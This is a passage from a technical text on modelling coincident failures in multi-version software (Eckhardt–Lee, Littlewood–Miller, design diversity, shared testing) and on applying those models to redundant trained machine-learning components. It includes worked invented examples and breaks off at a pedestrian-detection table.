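Majority voting helps on a given demand if θ, the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on that demand, is below one half, and hurts if θ is above one half. If θ is 0.1, a majority vote of three versions fails with probability 0.028. If θ is 0.6, voting raises the probability of failure from 0.6 to 0.648 with three versions and 0.683 with five, because most versions are wrong. If θ never exceeds one half on any demand, voting cannot make the average system worse than the average version, and adding versions cannot hurt.

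Eckhardt and Lee prove that even when some demands defeat most versions, voting does no harm on average if demands in every band of difficulty below one half are at least as common as those in the mirror-image band above it. For example, demands with a difficulty between 0.3 and 0.4 must be at least as common as those between 0.6 and 0.7. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The five-demand example violates it. Its mean pfd is only 0.0058, but more than half of the versions fail on each of *x*₃ and *x*₄. Applying the formula to the same table gives a mean pfd of 0.0063 for three versions with voting and 0.0066 for five. As the number of versions grows, the figure approaches 0.0085, the combined probability of *x*₃ and *x*₄. A low average pfd therefore doesn't guarantee that voting will help, although it would if failures were independent. A 1-out-of-2 system doesn't have this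 problem with missed demands, because θ² is never larger than θ.

Adding versions can also improve reliability at first and then reduce it. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's invented cases, a system of seven versions was the most reliable, and larger systems were worse, though still better than a single version. Even when adding versions always helps, a developer may need many more than expected. For a population with a mean pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁴ in which no demand causes more than a tenth of the versions to fail, five versions would be enough to get below 10⁻⁹ if failures were independent, but the model requires seventeen.

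No test in the 1986 experiment caused more than 30% of the programs to fail, which is consistent with the finding that voting helped on average. The software researcher Les Hatton had argued that diversity becomes more worthwhile as the versions get better. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) checked this on the 1986 data by recalculating the gain from three-version voting after leaving out the worst programs one at a time. Without the worst program, the gain fell from a factor of 19 to 11, but after several more removals it rose far above 19. The NASA experiment seemed to show the opposite trend. Voting improved reliability by a factor of 64 in a test condition where the average version had a pfd of 0.0064, but only by a factor of 2 in one where the pfd was 0.000038. The model allows for both patterns. A better development process lowers θ, but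 the benefit of redundancy depends on whether the process removes failures from the hardest demands or mainly from the easier ones.

### Averages and actual pairs

The variance term describes the average over all the pairs a process might produce, but a developer gets only one. In the five-demand example, no possible pair has a pfd of 0.0037. If each team's program is drawn independently, there is a 42% chance that the two have no failures in common, because exactly one of them is program 4. There is a 46% chance that both fail on exactly the same demands, so the second channel adds nothing. In the remaining 12% of cases, the pair has a pfd of 0.0045.

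Real programs differ just as much. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 of Knight and Leveson's tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of those and 613 others. Pairing them would have been no better than using the Virginia program alone. But another Irvine program failed on 260 tests, and the Virginia program passed all of them. Of the 162 pairs with one program from each university, 126 had no coincident failures.

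A pair with no failures in common does not refute the model. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing a coin twice and getting two heads, which doesn't show that the coin is biased. For the same reason, a developer can't use the model to determine how reliable a particular pair is. Estimating θ(*x*) for even one demand would take a large number of independently developed versions, and a project that needs two channels will not pay for hundreds. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure the reliability of the actual system.

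### The result does not depend on a bad specification

Uneven difficulty is enough to cause the dependence. Communication between teams, shared code or a flawed specification can add to it, but the derivation requires none of them. The versions also don't need to contain the same mistake. If half of the teams that fail on *x* make one error and the other half make a different one, both groups contribute equally to θ(*x*). Brilliant and colleagues found that both shared and different mistakes caused coincident failures in the student programs.

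An unclear requirement can raise θ for the demands it affects. If ambiguity were the whole explanation for correlated failures, a sufficiently careful specification would restore independence, but Eckhardt and Lee's model gives no reason to expect that. In recent papers, Ron and colleagues attribute Eckhardt and Lee's result to incomplete or ambiguous specifications that programmers with similar backgrounds misread in the same way, and Nogueira and colleagues list ambiguous specifications among the causes of the dependence in the 1986 experiment.

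The experiments don't support the hope that a clearer specification would make failures independent. Knight and Leveson ruled out a flawed specification as the cause, writing that none of the common faults involved ambiguity, inconsistency or deficiency in it. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguity about how to compare angles, but they classify the much more common mistake with the circles as an implementation error. Nogueira and colleagues chose programming-contest problems partly because their specifications are precise and unambiguous, and the failures were still dependent.

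The derivation does rely on both versions coming from the same development process, because only then does a single difficulty function describe them both.

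## Can deliberately different methods make failures independent?

A project manager can deliberately have two teams develop the same program in different ways. The teams might write in different languages, such as C and Pascal, use different algorithms, or test their programs differently. This is called *forced diversity*, and the hope is that one team will find easy what the other finds hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended the Eckhardt–Lee model to cover this case. In the resulting Littlewood–Miller model, versions can fail independently, or even fail together less often than independence predicts, but different working methods alone are far from enough to produce either result.

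### Two methodologies, two difficulty functions

A *methodology* is the set of constraints under which a team works, such as its language, tools and testing rules. In the model, the methodology determines how likely the team is to produce each possible program. A program that is likely under methodology A may be unlikely or impossible under methodology B, so each methodology has its own difficulty function. The function for A, θA(*x*), is the probability that a version developed under A fails on demand *x*, and θB(*x*) is defined the same way for B.

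The teams still work in isolation, so for any given demand

P(both fail on *x*) = θA(*x*) × θB(*x*).

To get the probability that both fail in operation, we average this product over the demand profile. The *covariance* of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Therefore

**P(both fail) = E[θA(*X*)] E[θB(*X*)] + Cov[θA(*X*), θB(*X*)].**

The first term is the product of the two mean pfds. If the two difficulty functions are the same, the covariance is the variance in the Eckhardt–Lee formula. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is positive if the demands that are hard under A tend to be hard under B too, and negative if they tend to be easy under B.

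Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, also give the conditional form:

P(B fails | A fails) = E[θB(*X*)] + Cov[θA(*X*), θB(*X*)] / E[θA(*X*)].

If the covariance is negative, channel B is less likely than usual to fail when channel A fails, because the demands A fails on tend to be ones B handles well.

### Opposite strengths are not enough

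In an invented example, 98% of demands are routine and no version ever fails on them. The other 2% are split equally between two difficult kinds. Methodologies A and B have opposite strengths, and so do C and D.

| Methodology | Difficulty, first kind | Difficulty, second kind | Mean pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 0.0012 |
| B | 2% | 10% | 0.0012 |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.002 |
| D | 0 | 20% | 0.002 |

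Two versions developed under A fail together with probability 0.000104. One version from A and one from B fail together with probability 0.00004, so forcing diversity makes joint failure 2.6 times less likely. If the failures were independent, that probability would be the product of the mean pfds, 0.00000144. The actual probability is 28 times higher because the covariance is positive, even though A is weak exactly where B is strong.

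The covariance is positive over the whole profile because of the routine demands. Among the difficult demands alone, it is negative. The pair fails on 0.2% of them, while independence would predict 0.36%. Over the whole profile, however, both difficulties are zero on 98% of demands and above zero on the same 2%. If the first version fails, we know that the demand is not routine, which makes the second version more likely to fail. The demand is also more likely to be of the kind that the second version handles better, but this effect is smaller.

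C and D do achieve a negative covariance. A version from either one can be faulty, but the two never fail together, because on every demand at least one of C and D always produces versions that work correctly. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, state the general rule that the expected pfd of the pair is zero if and only if, on every demand, at least one of the two difficulty functions is zero. This condition is fragile. If D's difficulty on the first kind of demand were 1% instead of zero, the pair would fail with probability 0.00002, nearly five times the product of the mean pfds.

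The Littlewood–Miller model permits different methods to produce negatively correlated failures but does not predict that they will, though people sometimes read it that way. Salako and Strigini point out that two development processes will always differ in some way, so the model applies to any two isolated teams, but this alone gives no reason to expect an especially low system pfd. Littlewood and colleagues think positive correlation is likely. If an engineer could justify a negative covariance, multiplying the two pfds would give a safe upper limit on the system's mean pfd, but Littlewood and colleagues currently see no way to justify one in a real application.

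### When a mixed pair is the better choice

Forced diversity can be worthwhile without making failures independent. The useful comparison for a manager is between a mixed pair and two versions from the same methodology. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, gives a short proof that starts from the fact that a square is never negative:

0 ≤ E[(θA(*X*) − θB(*X*))²] = E[θA(*X*)²] + E[θB(*X*)²] − 2E[θA(*X*)θB(*X*)].

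The three averages on the right are the expected pfds of an AA pair, a BB pair and an AB pair, so

pfd(AB) ≤ ½ [pfd(AA) + pfd(BB)].

If AA and BB pairs are equally good, an AB pair is therefore at least as good as either, and strictly better unless A and B have the same difficulty on every demand that can occur. By the same result, a manager who doesn't know which methodology makes better pairs will do at least as well, on average, by using one for each version as by tossing a coin to choose one for both.

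"Equally good" has to refer to pairs of versions here, rather than single versions. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of demand, with difficulties of 10% and 30% under one methodology and 0% and 40% under another. A single version from either methodology has a mean pfd of 0.2. Two versions from the first methodology fail together with probability 0.05, but a mixed pair fails together with probability 0.06. Littlewood and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that forced diversity always gives a better expected result if the version reliabilities stay the same.

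Systems with more channels follow a similar rule, as long as one working channel is enough. Littlewood and colleagues report that, with five channels and three methodologies, AABBC is better than AAABC, "all things being equal". The same algebra makes that condition precise by showing that the expected pfd of AABBC is never higher than the average for AAABC and ABBBC. Spreading the versions evenly is therefore best if those two systems are equally good.

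### A weak partner can make the pair worse

When one methodology is better than the other, the theorem no longer determines which pair is best. If A has a lower difficulty than B on every demand, an AA pair is best, followed by AB and then BB, so combining the two methodologies leads to more failures than using A for both versions.

The same can happen when the weaker methodology has some strengths. Suppose we pair A from the example above with a methodology W, whose difficulties are 6% on the first kind of demand and 50% on the second. W is better than A on the first kind, where A is weakest. But an AW pair fails with probability 0.00016, compared with 0.000104 for an AA pair, because W fails so often on the second kind that its failures coincide with even A's rare ones there.

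By definition, an AB pair has a lower joint pfd than an AA pair exactly when a B version is less likely than a second A version to fail on a demand where one A version has already failed. In the example, the probability of failing on such a demand is 8.7% for a second A version and 13.3% for W. Salako proves an equivalent condition by treating difficulty functions as vectors and using the angle between them. The more unequal the methodologies are, the wider that angle must be for the AB pair to have the lower joint pfd.

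Weak methodologies can also make the best pair. Single versions from C and D are less reliable than those from A and B, but a CD pair never fails, while AA and AB pairs can. Littlewood and colleagues note that a manager would need detailed statistics on each method's effects to recognise such a case, and those are rarely available.

### Diversity can harm a majority vote

None of these guarantees holds for a three-channel system that needs at least two channels to be right. Littlewood and colleagues report that one can construct methodologies with equal probabilities of failure on demand for which three versions built with different methodologies do worse than three versions built with the same methodology, and those do worse than three copies of a single program.

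Three difficult demands are enough for an example. Each occurs with probability 0.001, and every version handles all other demands correctly. Versions from methodology F fail with probability 0.9 on each of the first and second demands, those from G on the second and third, and those from H on the first and third.

| System | Expected pfd |
|---|---|
| One version | 0.0018 |
| Three copies of one version, majority vote | 0.0018 |
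| Three versions from F, majority vote | 0.00194 |
| One version each from F, G and H, majority vote | 0.00243 |
| Two versions from F, either one sufficient | 0.00162 |
| One version each from F and G, either one sufficient | 0.00081 |

Most versions from two of the three methodologies fail on each difficult demand, so the majority in the mixed system is usually wrong on all three demands. With three versions from F, the majority is usually wrong on only two. If one correct channel is enough, the same differences between methodologies halve the pfd.

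The example depends on very high difficulties. If they were 10% instead of 90%, the mixed system would be the best of the three voting systems, with an expected pfd of 0.00003. When every difficulty is small, most failures of a majority vote involve exactly two failed versions, so the reasoning about pairs is approximately right. But a developer seldom knows that no demand makes most versions fail. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* found no simple rule for choosing the best two-out-of-three system without assumptions that nobody can check in practice.

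### Negative correlation in real programs

Littlewood and Miller used two sets of real programs to estimate the correlation between difficulty functions. The correlation was positive for the Launch Interceptor programs, with the two universities treated as the two methodologies, and negative for an experiment in which John Knight and Paul Ammann had deliberately planted faults in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case "rather a contrived one", but it shows that negative correlation is possible. Establishing the negative result took 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, more than any ordinary project would have.

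Salako looked at why negative correlation is so rare. Among the 27 Launch Interceptor programs, the only pairs without positive correlation were those that never failed together at all. Rewriting the covariance for two particular versions helps to explain this:

Cov = P(both fail) × P(neither fails) − P(only A fails) × P(only B fails).

For reliable versions, the probability that neither fails is close to 1, while the product on the right is tiny. If each version fails alone on one demand in a thousand, a negative covariance requires them to fail together on fewer than about one demand in a million. If two programs each failed alone 700 times in a test of a million inputs, a single shared failure would make their failures positively correlated. The same identity holds for the averages in the Littlewood–Miller model, so two methodologies must meet an equally strict condition.

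Salako also describes a study of thousands of C, C++ and Pascal programs submitted to a programming-contest website for three problems. Pairs of programs in different languages failed together somewhat more often than independence would predict. When the researchers removed the least reliable programs, to imitate a better development process, the positive correlation mattered more, and the benefit of a second version fell further below what independence would give. But for one problem, the correlation became much weaker once the remaining programs were very reliable. Using different languages did not produce negative correlation on average for any of the three problems.

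### Influences that reach both teams

The Littlewood–Miller model keeps the independent sampling assumption, but real teams receive the same corrections to the specification and may face the same deadline. Salako and Strigini extended the model to allow for this.

A shared background does not necessarily violate the assumption. Suppose both teams learned from a textbook with the wrong rule for leap years. Both difficulty functions will be high for dates in leap years, which raises the covariance between them. But if we know which textbook the teams used, one team's failure on a particular date gives us no further information about the other team. The shared background is part of θA and θB, and the teams still make their remaining choices separately.

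The assumption fails when both teams are exposed to something that could have turned out differently, or whose value we don't know. Salako and Strigini call this a *common influence*. Suppose the client is equally likely to give both teams a short deadline or a long one. Under the short deadline, each team has a 30% chance of producing a version that fails on a particular demand *x*, and under the long deadline, a 10% chance. The difficulty of *x* is the average, 20%, for both teams. Multiplying the two difficulties gives a 4% chance that both versions fail on *x*, but the correct figure is 5%, the average of 9% under the short deadline and 1% under the long one.

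If *I* stands for the common influences, and θA(*x*, *I*) is the difficulty of *x* once their values are known, the general formula is

θAB(*x*) = θA(*x*) θB(*x*) + Cov[θA(*x*, *I*), θB(*x*, *I*)].

Here θAB(*x*) is the probability that both versions fail on *x*, and the covariance is over the possible values of the influences. Averaging over the demand profile gives the expected pfd of the system:

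P(both fail) = E[θA(*X*)] E[θB(*X*)] + Cov[θA(*X*), θB(*X*)] + E[Cov[θA(*X*, *I*), θB(*X*, *I*) | *X*]].

The middle term comes from demands that are hard under both methodologies, and the last term comes from events that affect both developments. If the two processes are identical, neither term can be negative. Perfect isolation is then the most optimistic assumption, so the Eckhardt–Lee warning applies even more strongly to teams that share influences.

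With different processes, the last term can be negative, and a manager might be able to arrange this deliberately. Suppose each team can use one of two algorithms, one that fails on demand *x* 20% of the time and one that never does. If each team picks at random, both fail on *x* with probability 1%. If the manager instead requires the second team to use the algorithm the first did not choose, they never fail on *x* together, so the system is more reliable even though the teams are less independent.

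### When sharing tests or information helps

A common influence can also improve a system while making its failures more correlated, if it improves the individual versions enough to compensate. Suppose every version starts with a fault that causes failure on demand *x*, and a randomly chosen test suite has a 50% chance of exposing it. Without testing, both versions always fail on *x*. If both teams use the same suite, the fault survives in both versions half the time. If each team draws its own suite, it survives in both only a quarter of the time.

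Popov and Littlewood analyzed the general case, assuming that testers detect every failure and fix its cause without adding new faults. If each version is tested with its own independently chosen suite, the versions still fail independently on each demand. If the versions come from one methodology, sharing a suite adds a variance term to the probability that both fail, so the system is worse on average than with two separate suites of the same kind. If the methodologies differ, the extra term is a covariance, which could be positive or negative. Popov and Littlewood could not say what would make it negative.

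The best policy also depends on whether tests take more effort to generate or to run. If they are hard to generate but easy to run, the developer can combine the two suites and run all the tests on both versions. Under the same assumptions, this cannot make the system worse than running one suite on each version, and it will usually make it better. If running the tests takes most of the effort, separate suites are preferable.

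In *back-to-back testing*, testers run both versions on the same inputs and investigate only when the outputs differ, so they don't have to work out the right answers. In the worst case, whenever both versions fail on the same input, they give the same wrong output. Testing then removes only faults that the other channel would have covered anyway, so the individual versions improve but the system's pfd does not change.

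Communication between teams involves the same trade-off. Popov and Littlewood suggest treating a clarification sent to both teams as a shared test that covers a small part of the demand space. A correct clarification removes failures from both versions, but a wrong one can introduce the same failures into both. Salako and Strigini conclude that two teams that exchange some information may produce a better system than either completely isolated teams or a single version. Whether they do depends on probabilities that the model cannot supply.

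### Three changes that cannot raise the expected pfd

Salako and Strigini proved three theorems about changes to the development process for a 1-out-of-2 system. Under the stated conditions, each change either lowers the system's expected probability of failure on demand or leaves it the same.

| Change | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Replace a common influence with two separate ones, when the two development processes are identical | The common influences are independent of one another. The two replacements are independent and have the same probabilities as the original. Nothing else in either process changes. |
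| Make the same replacement when the processes differ | All of the above. In addition, the influence has a non-negative covariance between the two difficulties, for every demand and every value of the other influences. |
| Use process α for one version and process β for the other | Two α versions and two β versions would have the same expected system pfd. |

Drawing a separate test suite for each version is an example of the first change, but cancelling the shared tests is not, because that would also make both versions less reliable.

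The extra condition for different processes is plausible for a deadline, since more time should make every demand easier for both teams. If the covariance is negative instead, the teams should keep the common influence.

The last theorem extends the result about equally good pairs to teams that share influences. It still assumes that pairs produced by α would be as good as pairs produced by β, which does not follow from α and β producing equally reliable single versions.

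The main difficulty in practice is keeping everything else the same. A manager could free one version from the common deadline by buying it off the shelf, but its development process would differ in many other ways too, so the theorem may no longer apply. The theorems also don't give the size of the expected improvement. Like the Eckhardt–Lee result, they concern averages, so they can guide a decision about how to build a system but cannot show that the finished system is reliable.

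### From different methods to different failures

Failures are independent on average only if the covariance terms sum to zero. Whether they do depends on the probability of failure on each demand, weighted by how often that demand occurs. A list of differences between two processes includes neither these probabilities nor the frequencies, so it can't show that the sum is zero.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* gives a reason to expect some benefit. It treats a methodology as a series of decisions and shows that different decisions are likely to lead to different behaviour. That supports forcing diversity when the cost is reasonable, but different behaviour can still leave a large positive covariance, as it did for A and B.

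*A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) traces how a management decision can affect failures. The decision changes how people work, which may change the mistakes they make. Those mistakes may lead to different faults, and the faults may cause failures on different demands. The effect can disappear at any step. Even where the decision did not help, failures may differ by chance, because the same mistake may cause a failure in one program and be harmless in another whose other code is different.

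Engineers usually know which mistakes a method makes more or less likely, but they seldom know how often those mistakes cause failures in operation. The effect of combining several differences is even harder to predict. A manager may know how much two languages differ in their effects, and how much two testing methods do, without knowing which language to combine with which testing method. Prediction is difficult even when channels measure different physical quantities. Littlewood and colleagues say that different sensors are a good defence against sensor faults, but that any claim of low correlation between design faults in the processing needs its own evidence.

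Littlewood and Strigini suggest asking whether a method's weakness comes with a compensating strength. For example, C checks data types less strictly than Pascal. If strict checking prevents mistakes everywhere, the C team should add a checking tool, even though this makes the two processes more alike. But if strict checking also makes a few complicated routines much harder to write, the C versions may be strong on exactly the demands where the Pascal versions are weak, and adding the tool could make the system worse. The decision is hardest when a manager knows that one process is less reliable but doesn't know where its strengths are, and so can't tell whether using it for the second channel will help.

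## How do these models apply to a component trained on data?

The Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models require only a process, not necessarily programming, that could have produced many different versions, and a probability for each demand that the resulting version fails on it. Collecting data and training a model on it is such a process, so both formulas apply once each term has a counterpart.

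| Term | Written program | Trained component |
|---|---|---|
| Version | A finished program | A trained model whose parameters no longer change |
| Methodology | Language, tools and testing rules | The sourcing recipe plus the training procedure |
| Random selection | Which program the team happens to write | Which examples the developers happen to collect, which labels the annotators give them, and which random numbers the training uses |
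| Difficulty θ(*x*) | Share of possible teams whose program fails on *x* | Share of repetitions of the whole process whose model fails on *x* |

Training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the *seed* determines both. Repeating the whole process means using new examples, new labels and a new seed. If a developer instead repeats the training on one fixed collection, the share of failures measures only how difficult *x* is for models trained on that collection.

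Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, also apply the Littlewood–Miller model to trained networks. They note that a network's design choices result from its structure, the data and the training method, whereas programmers make design choices explicitly.

### How well does the translation fit?

The failure models apply exactly to a finished machine-learnt model. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines such a model's probability of failure in the same way as a program's pfd, counting every incorrect response as a failure. Salako and Strigini point out that the score function can be a probability, instead of 0 or 1, for a component that can respond differently to the same input on different occasions.

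Random selection is more literal for a trained model than for a program, because a network can be trained again with a different random seed. Eckhardt and Lee had to imagine a population of programmers, and Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen, in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, still described difficulty as an abstract concept before they measured it for real programs. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. Of these networks, 64% misclassified one test photograph and 39% misclassified another, so those percentages are the photographs' difficulties for models trained on that collection.

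The networks were almost equally good overall. The best and worst differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test photographs, but Jordan estimates that the networks' true error rates had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. A network's failure on one photograph is therefore very weak evidence about its chance of failing on another. Jordan calls this property "independent errors", using "independent" in yet another sense, since it concerns a single network's failures on different photographs. Redundancy depends on whether two networks fail on the same photograph. Across the whole test set, they still do so more often than they would if they failed independently of each other, because some photographs are much harder than others.

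These models are harder to apply when we have to decide what counts as a failure. Suppose an image contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Nagao and Machida point out that if we count by image, both detectors have failed and the second adds nothing. If we count by object, both fail on only one of the three objects.

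Developers also have to decide how closely a predicted box must match the correct one. The usual measure, *intersection over union*, divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. A box of the right size but shifted left by a third of its width scores 0.5, which one rule might accept and another reject. For the braking system, the failure that matters is stopping too late or not at all, so missing a pedestrian in a single frame may be harmless. Misses and false alarms also need separate difficulty functions, because a second channel that can apply the brakes protects only against misses.

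The models assume that every demand has a correct response, but sometimes the input doesn't determine that response. A person and a post may produce the same grey smudge in fog. If we define the demand as the image, two detectors no longer fail independently on it, because whether each is right depends on what is really there. Defining the demand as the situation solves this problem. The person and the post are then two demands, and a detector that reports no pedestrian fails only on the first. But engineers often have only the image and someone's label for it. If that label is wrong and both detectors are right, the test wrongly records a coincident failure.

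Eckhardt and Lee assume that each demand is drawn independently from a fixed profile, but a car may move from dry summer roads to wet winter ones. If the recipe stays the same, so does θ(*x*), and only the weights in the average change. But the versions may differ more in the new environment than they did in the old one. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object.

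### What makes an input hard for a learner?

Some inputs are hard because the training data contains few examples like them. Suppose a wheelchair user at night appears in one street image in 100,000, and a developer collects 100,000 images. There is a 37% chance that the collection contains no such image, and a 14% chance that two such collections both contain none. If the scene is ten times rarer, these figures rise to 90% and 82%. A second collection gathered by the same method can fill gaps that arose by chance, but it probably won't help with scenes that the method hardly ever captures.

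Other inputs lack the necessary information. If a van hides a pedestrian completely, no training set will let a detector see the person in that image. Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* uses the term *noise* for the error that remains even with the best possible prediction. Drawing a second training set does not change this error, but adding a second camera in a different position might.

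Labels for ambiguous cases are partly a matter of chance. If the instructions don't say whether someone on a scooter is a pedestrian, annotators will make different choices, and a second draw will change the labels on individual images but not the overall tendency. If 70% of annotators leave scooter riders out, about 70% of the riders will be unlabeled in both collections, and both detectors may learn to ignore them.

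A misleading correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but not on the road. If nearly all the pedestrians in a collection are standing on pavements, a detector may come to rely on the pavement and miss someone walking along a motorway. A larger or second collection from the same streets is unlikely to help because it would contain the same pattern, but data from somewhere else might. Rosales and colleagues suggest comparing which parts of an image influence each model's answer, since two models can give the same answer using different parts of the image.

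Finally, the structure of a network can make some inputs harder than others. Rosales and colleagues tested several networks on photographs with lines drawn over them. ResNet50 and EfficientNet-b7 were about equally accurate on clean photographs (76% and 75%), but on the altered ones ResNet50 fell to 35% and EfficientNet-b7 to 51%. Size does not seem to fully explain the difference, because ResNet152 is nearly as large as EfficientNet-b7 but was only 40% accurate on the altered photographs.

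*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) describes an extreme case. A *parity* function reports whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string of bits is odd or even. Standard training makes small changes to a network's parameters to bring its outputs closer to the correct ones. For parities over enough randomly chosen positions, almost no small change helps noticeably, so the network fails to learn the function in any reasonable time, even with fresh examples. The result shows that more data cannot overcome every limit of a learner, although recognising pedestrians is not a parity problem.

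### What retraining on fresh data can remove

For any demand, θ² = θ − θ(1 − θ). Averaging over the demand profile gives

**E[θ(*X*)²] = E[θ(*X*)] − E[θ(*X*)(1 − θ(*X*))].**

The left side is the probability that two models from the same recipe both fail. The first term on the right is the pfd of one model, and also of a system with two identical copies of it. The last term is therefore the benefit of replacing one copy with a newly trained model. It is largest for demands on which half of the models fail, and zero for demands on which all or none of them fail.

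Statisticians divide a learner's error in a similar way. *Bias* is the part that persists from one training set to the next, and *variance* is the part that changes. For squared errors, the average error on an input is the square of the bias plus the variance. The score function should ideally be 0 and its average is θ, so its squared bias is θ² and its variance is θ(1 − θ), which add up to θ. The probability that both models fail is the average squared bias. Retraining on fresh data removes only the failures due to variance.

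Domingos defines bias and variance differently for answers that are simply right or wrong. A learner is biased on an input if its most common answer is wrong, and its variance is the share of answers that differ from the most common one. With two classes and no noise, inputs with θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.9 both have a variance of 0.1, but the learner is biased only on the second. Retraining lowers the failure probability of a 1-out-of-2 system by 0.09 on both inputs. A majority vote of three lowers the failure probability on the first input but raises it on the second.

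With more than two classes, the correct answer can be the most common one even when most models are wrong. If 40% of models answer correctly and the rest are split evenly among three wrong answers, θ is 0.6, but a large group that chooses the most common answer will usually be right. The rule that voting hurts when θ is above one half therefore applies only when the system requires more than half the votes.

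Models with the same error rate can benefit from redundancy by different amounts. Jordan weakened the training of an image classifier either by discarding 80% of the training photographs or by turning off *data augmentation*, which randomly flips, shifts and partly covers the photographs during training. Each change reduced average accuracy to about 87.5%. Combining many networks raised accuracy to 91.2% when they were trained without augmentation, but only to 89.8% when they were trained on fewer photographs. The networks trained without augmentation also varied more from run to run, which suggests that variance caused more of their errors.

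We can also separate the effect of new data from the effect of a new seed. Let *D* be a training collection and θ(*x*, *D*) the share of seeds that lead to failure on *x* with that collection. Then

θ(*x*) = θ(*x*)² + Var[θ(*x*, *D*)] + E[θ(*x*, *D*)(1 − θ(*x*, *D*))],

where the variance and the average are taken over the collections that the recipe might produce.

For example, suppose half of all collections contain enough wheelchair users, and 10% of the models trained on them fail on a particular demand. Of the models trained on the other half, 50% fail on it. The difficulty θ(*x*) is then 30%, which the formula splits into 9%, 4% and 17%. Two identical copies both fail with probability 30%. Two models with different seeds but the same collection both fail with probability 13%. Two models with separate collections from the same recipe both fail with probability 9%, which only a different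 recipe can remove.

For some learners, changing the random seed makes almost no difference. When Jordan repeatedly trained a linear model with a single best solution, its accuracy varied by less than 0.01 percentage points. Retraining gives two channels of this kind no benefit unless they use separate data.

Estimating these terms takes many training runs. Kohavi and Wolpert's *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* showed that the obvious estimates from observed frequencies are skewed. With one training run, the observed failure rate on each input is either 0 or 1, so all failures look like bias.

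### Shared guidelines and pretrained backbones

Two data suppliers may follow the same labelling guidelines. If the engineer knows their contents, the guidelines' effect belongs in θA and θB, like that of the textbook both programming teams had learned from. For example, if the guidelines exclude anyone more than half hidden, such people become difficult under both recipes, which raises the covariance between θA and θB over the demand profile.

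But if both suppliers ask about scooter riders and receive the same answer, which the engineer doesn't know, that answer is a common influence, like the client's unknown deadline.

The same distinction applies to a *pretrained backbone*, a network that someone has already trained on a large, general dataset and that a developer trains further for a particular task. Suppose a demand has a difficulty of 50% with one backbone and 10% with another, and each vendor is equally likely to use either backbone.

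| What the engineer knows about the backbones | Probability that both models fail |
|---|---|
| Both vendors use the first one | 25% |
| Both vendors use the second one | 1% |
| Both vendors use the same one, but it could be either | 13% |
| Each vendor chose independently | 9% |
| The vendors use different ones | 5% |

The calculation depends on what the engineer knows, but the models stay the same. Buying from two vendors does not establish that the backbones differ. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses generative models that write and test software, calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence. Vendors train on overlapping public data, adapt the same base models and test against the same collections of problems.

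Developers can also create a common influence on purpose. Gottschalk and colleagues trained two networks together with a penalty for failing on the same inputs, which breaks the independent sampling assumption. A mild penalty reduced the correlation between their failures to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5% to almost 94.5%.

### Disagreement and joint failure

If we add the error rates of two models, *p*A and *p*B, we count each joint failure twice and each failure of a single model once:

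*p*A + *p*B = 2P(both fail) + P(exactly one fails).

When there are only two possible answers, the models disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. If *d* is the share of inputs on which they disagree, then

**P(both fail) = ½(*p*A + *p*B) − ½*d*.**

For two models with the same error rate, the probability that both fail is the error rate minus half the disagreement rate. This holds however similar or different their training was. Measuring the disagreement rate doesn't require correct labels, although measuring the error rate does.

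With more than two answers, both models can be wrong and still disagree. If one calls a pedestrian a cyclist and the other calls the same person a road sign, that joint failure counts toward *d*. Subtracting half of *d* then removes too much, so the formula gives only a lower bound. If each model is wrong on 10% of inputs and they disagree on 12%, they both fail on at least 4%.

Some authors, such as Rosales and colleagues, instead define disagreement as the share of inputs on which exactly one model is right. The identity then holds for any number of answers, but measuring disagreement requires correct labels. Kuncheva and Whitaker, in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, studied ten measures of diversity because diversity had no generally accepted definition. Two of the ten were disagreement and *double fault*, the share of inputs on which both models fail.

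Jordan discusses a property of trained networks, *class-wise calibration*, that limits the benefit of redundancy. Suppose 70% of the networks from repeated training runs report a pedestrian in each of a certain group of images. If the training procedure is class-wise calibrated, 70% of those images contain one. A randomly chosen network is then wrong on 42% of the group, and two networks are both wrong on 21%. The second figure is half the first for any percentage. When there are two possible answers, the joint error rate of two networks from a calibrated procedure is therefore half the error rate of one, counting misses and false alarms together. If each network had an error rate of 10⁻³, the pair would have a joint error rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, whereas independence would predict 10⁻⁶.

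Calibration holds only approximately in practice. It is also a property of repeated runs of one training procedure, so the result does not apply to two models trained by different procedures.

### An example with three kinds of scene

Suppose every demand includes a pedestrian, and the demands fall into three groups. Within each group, every demand is equally difficult for a given recipe. The numbers are invented.

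| Scene | Weight | θA | θB | θC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.0065 |
| Night rain | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Occluded (partly hidden) pedestrian | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.001 |

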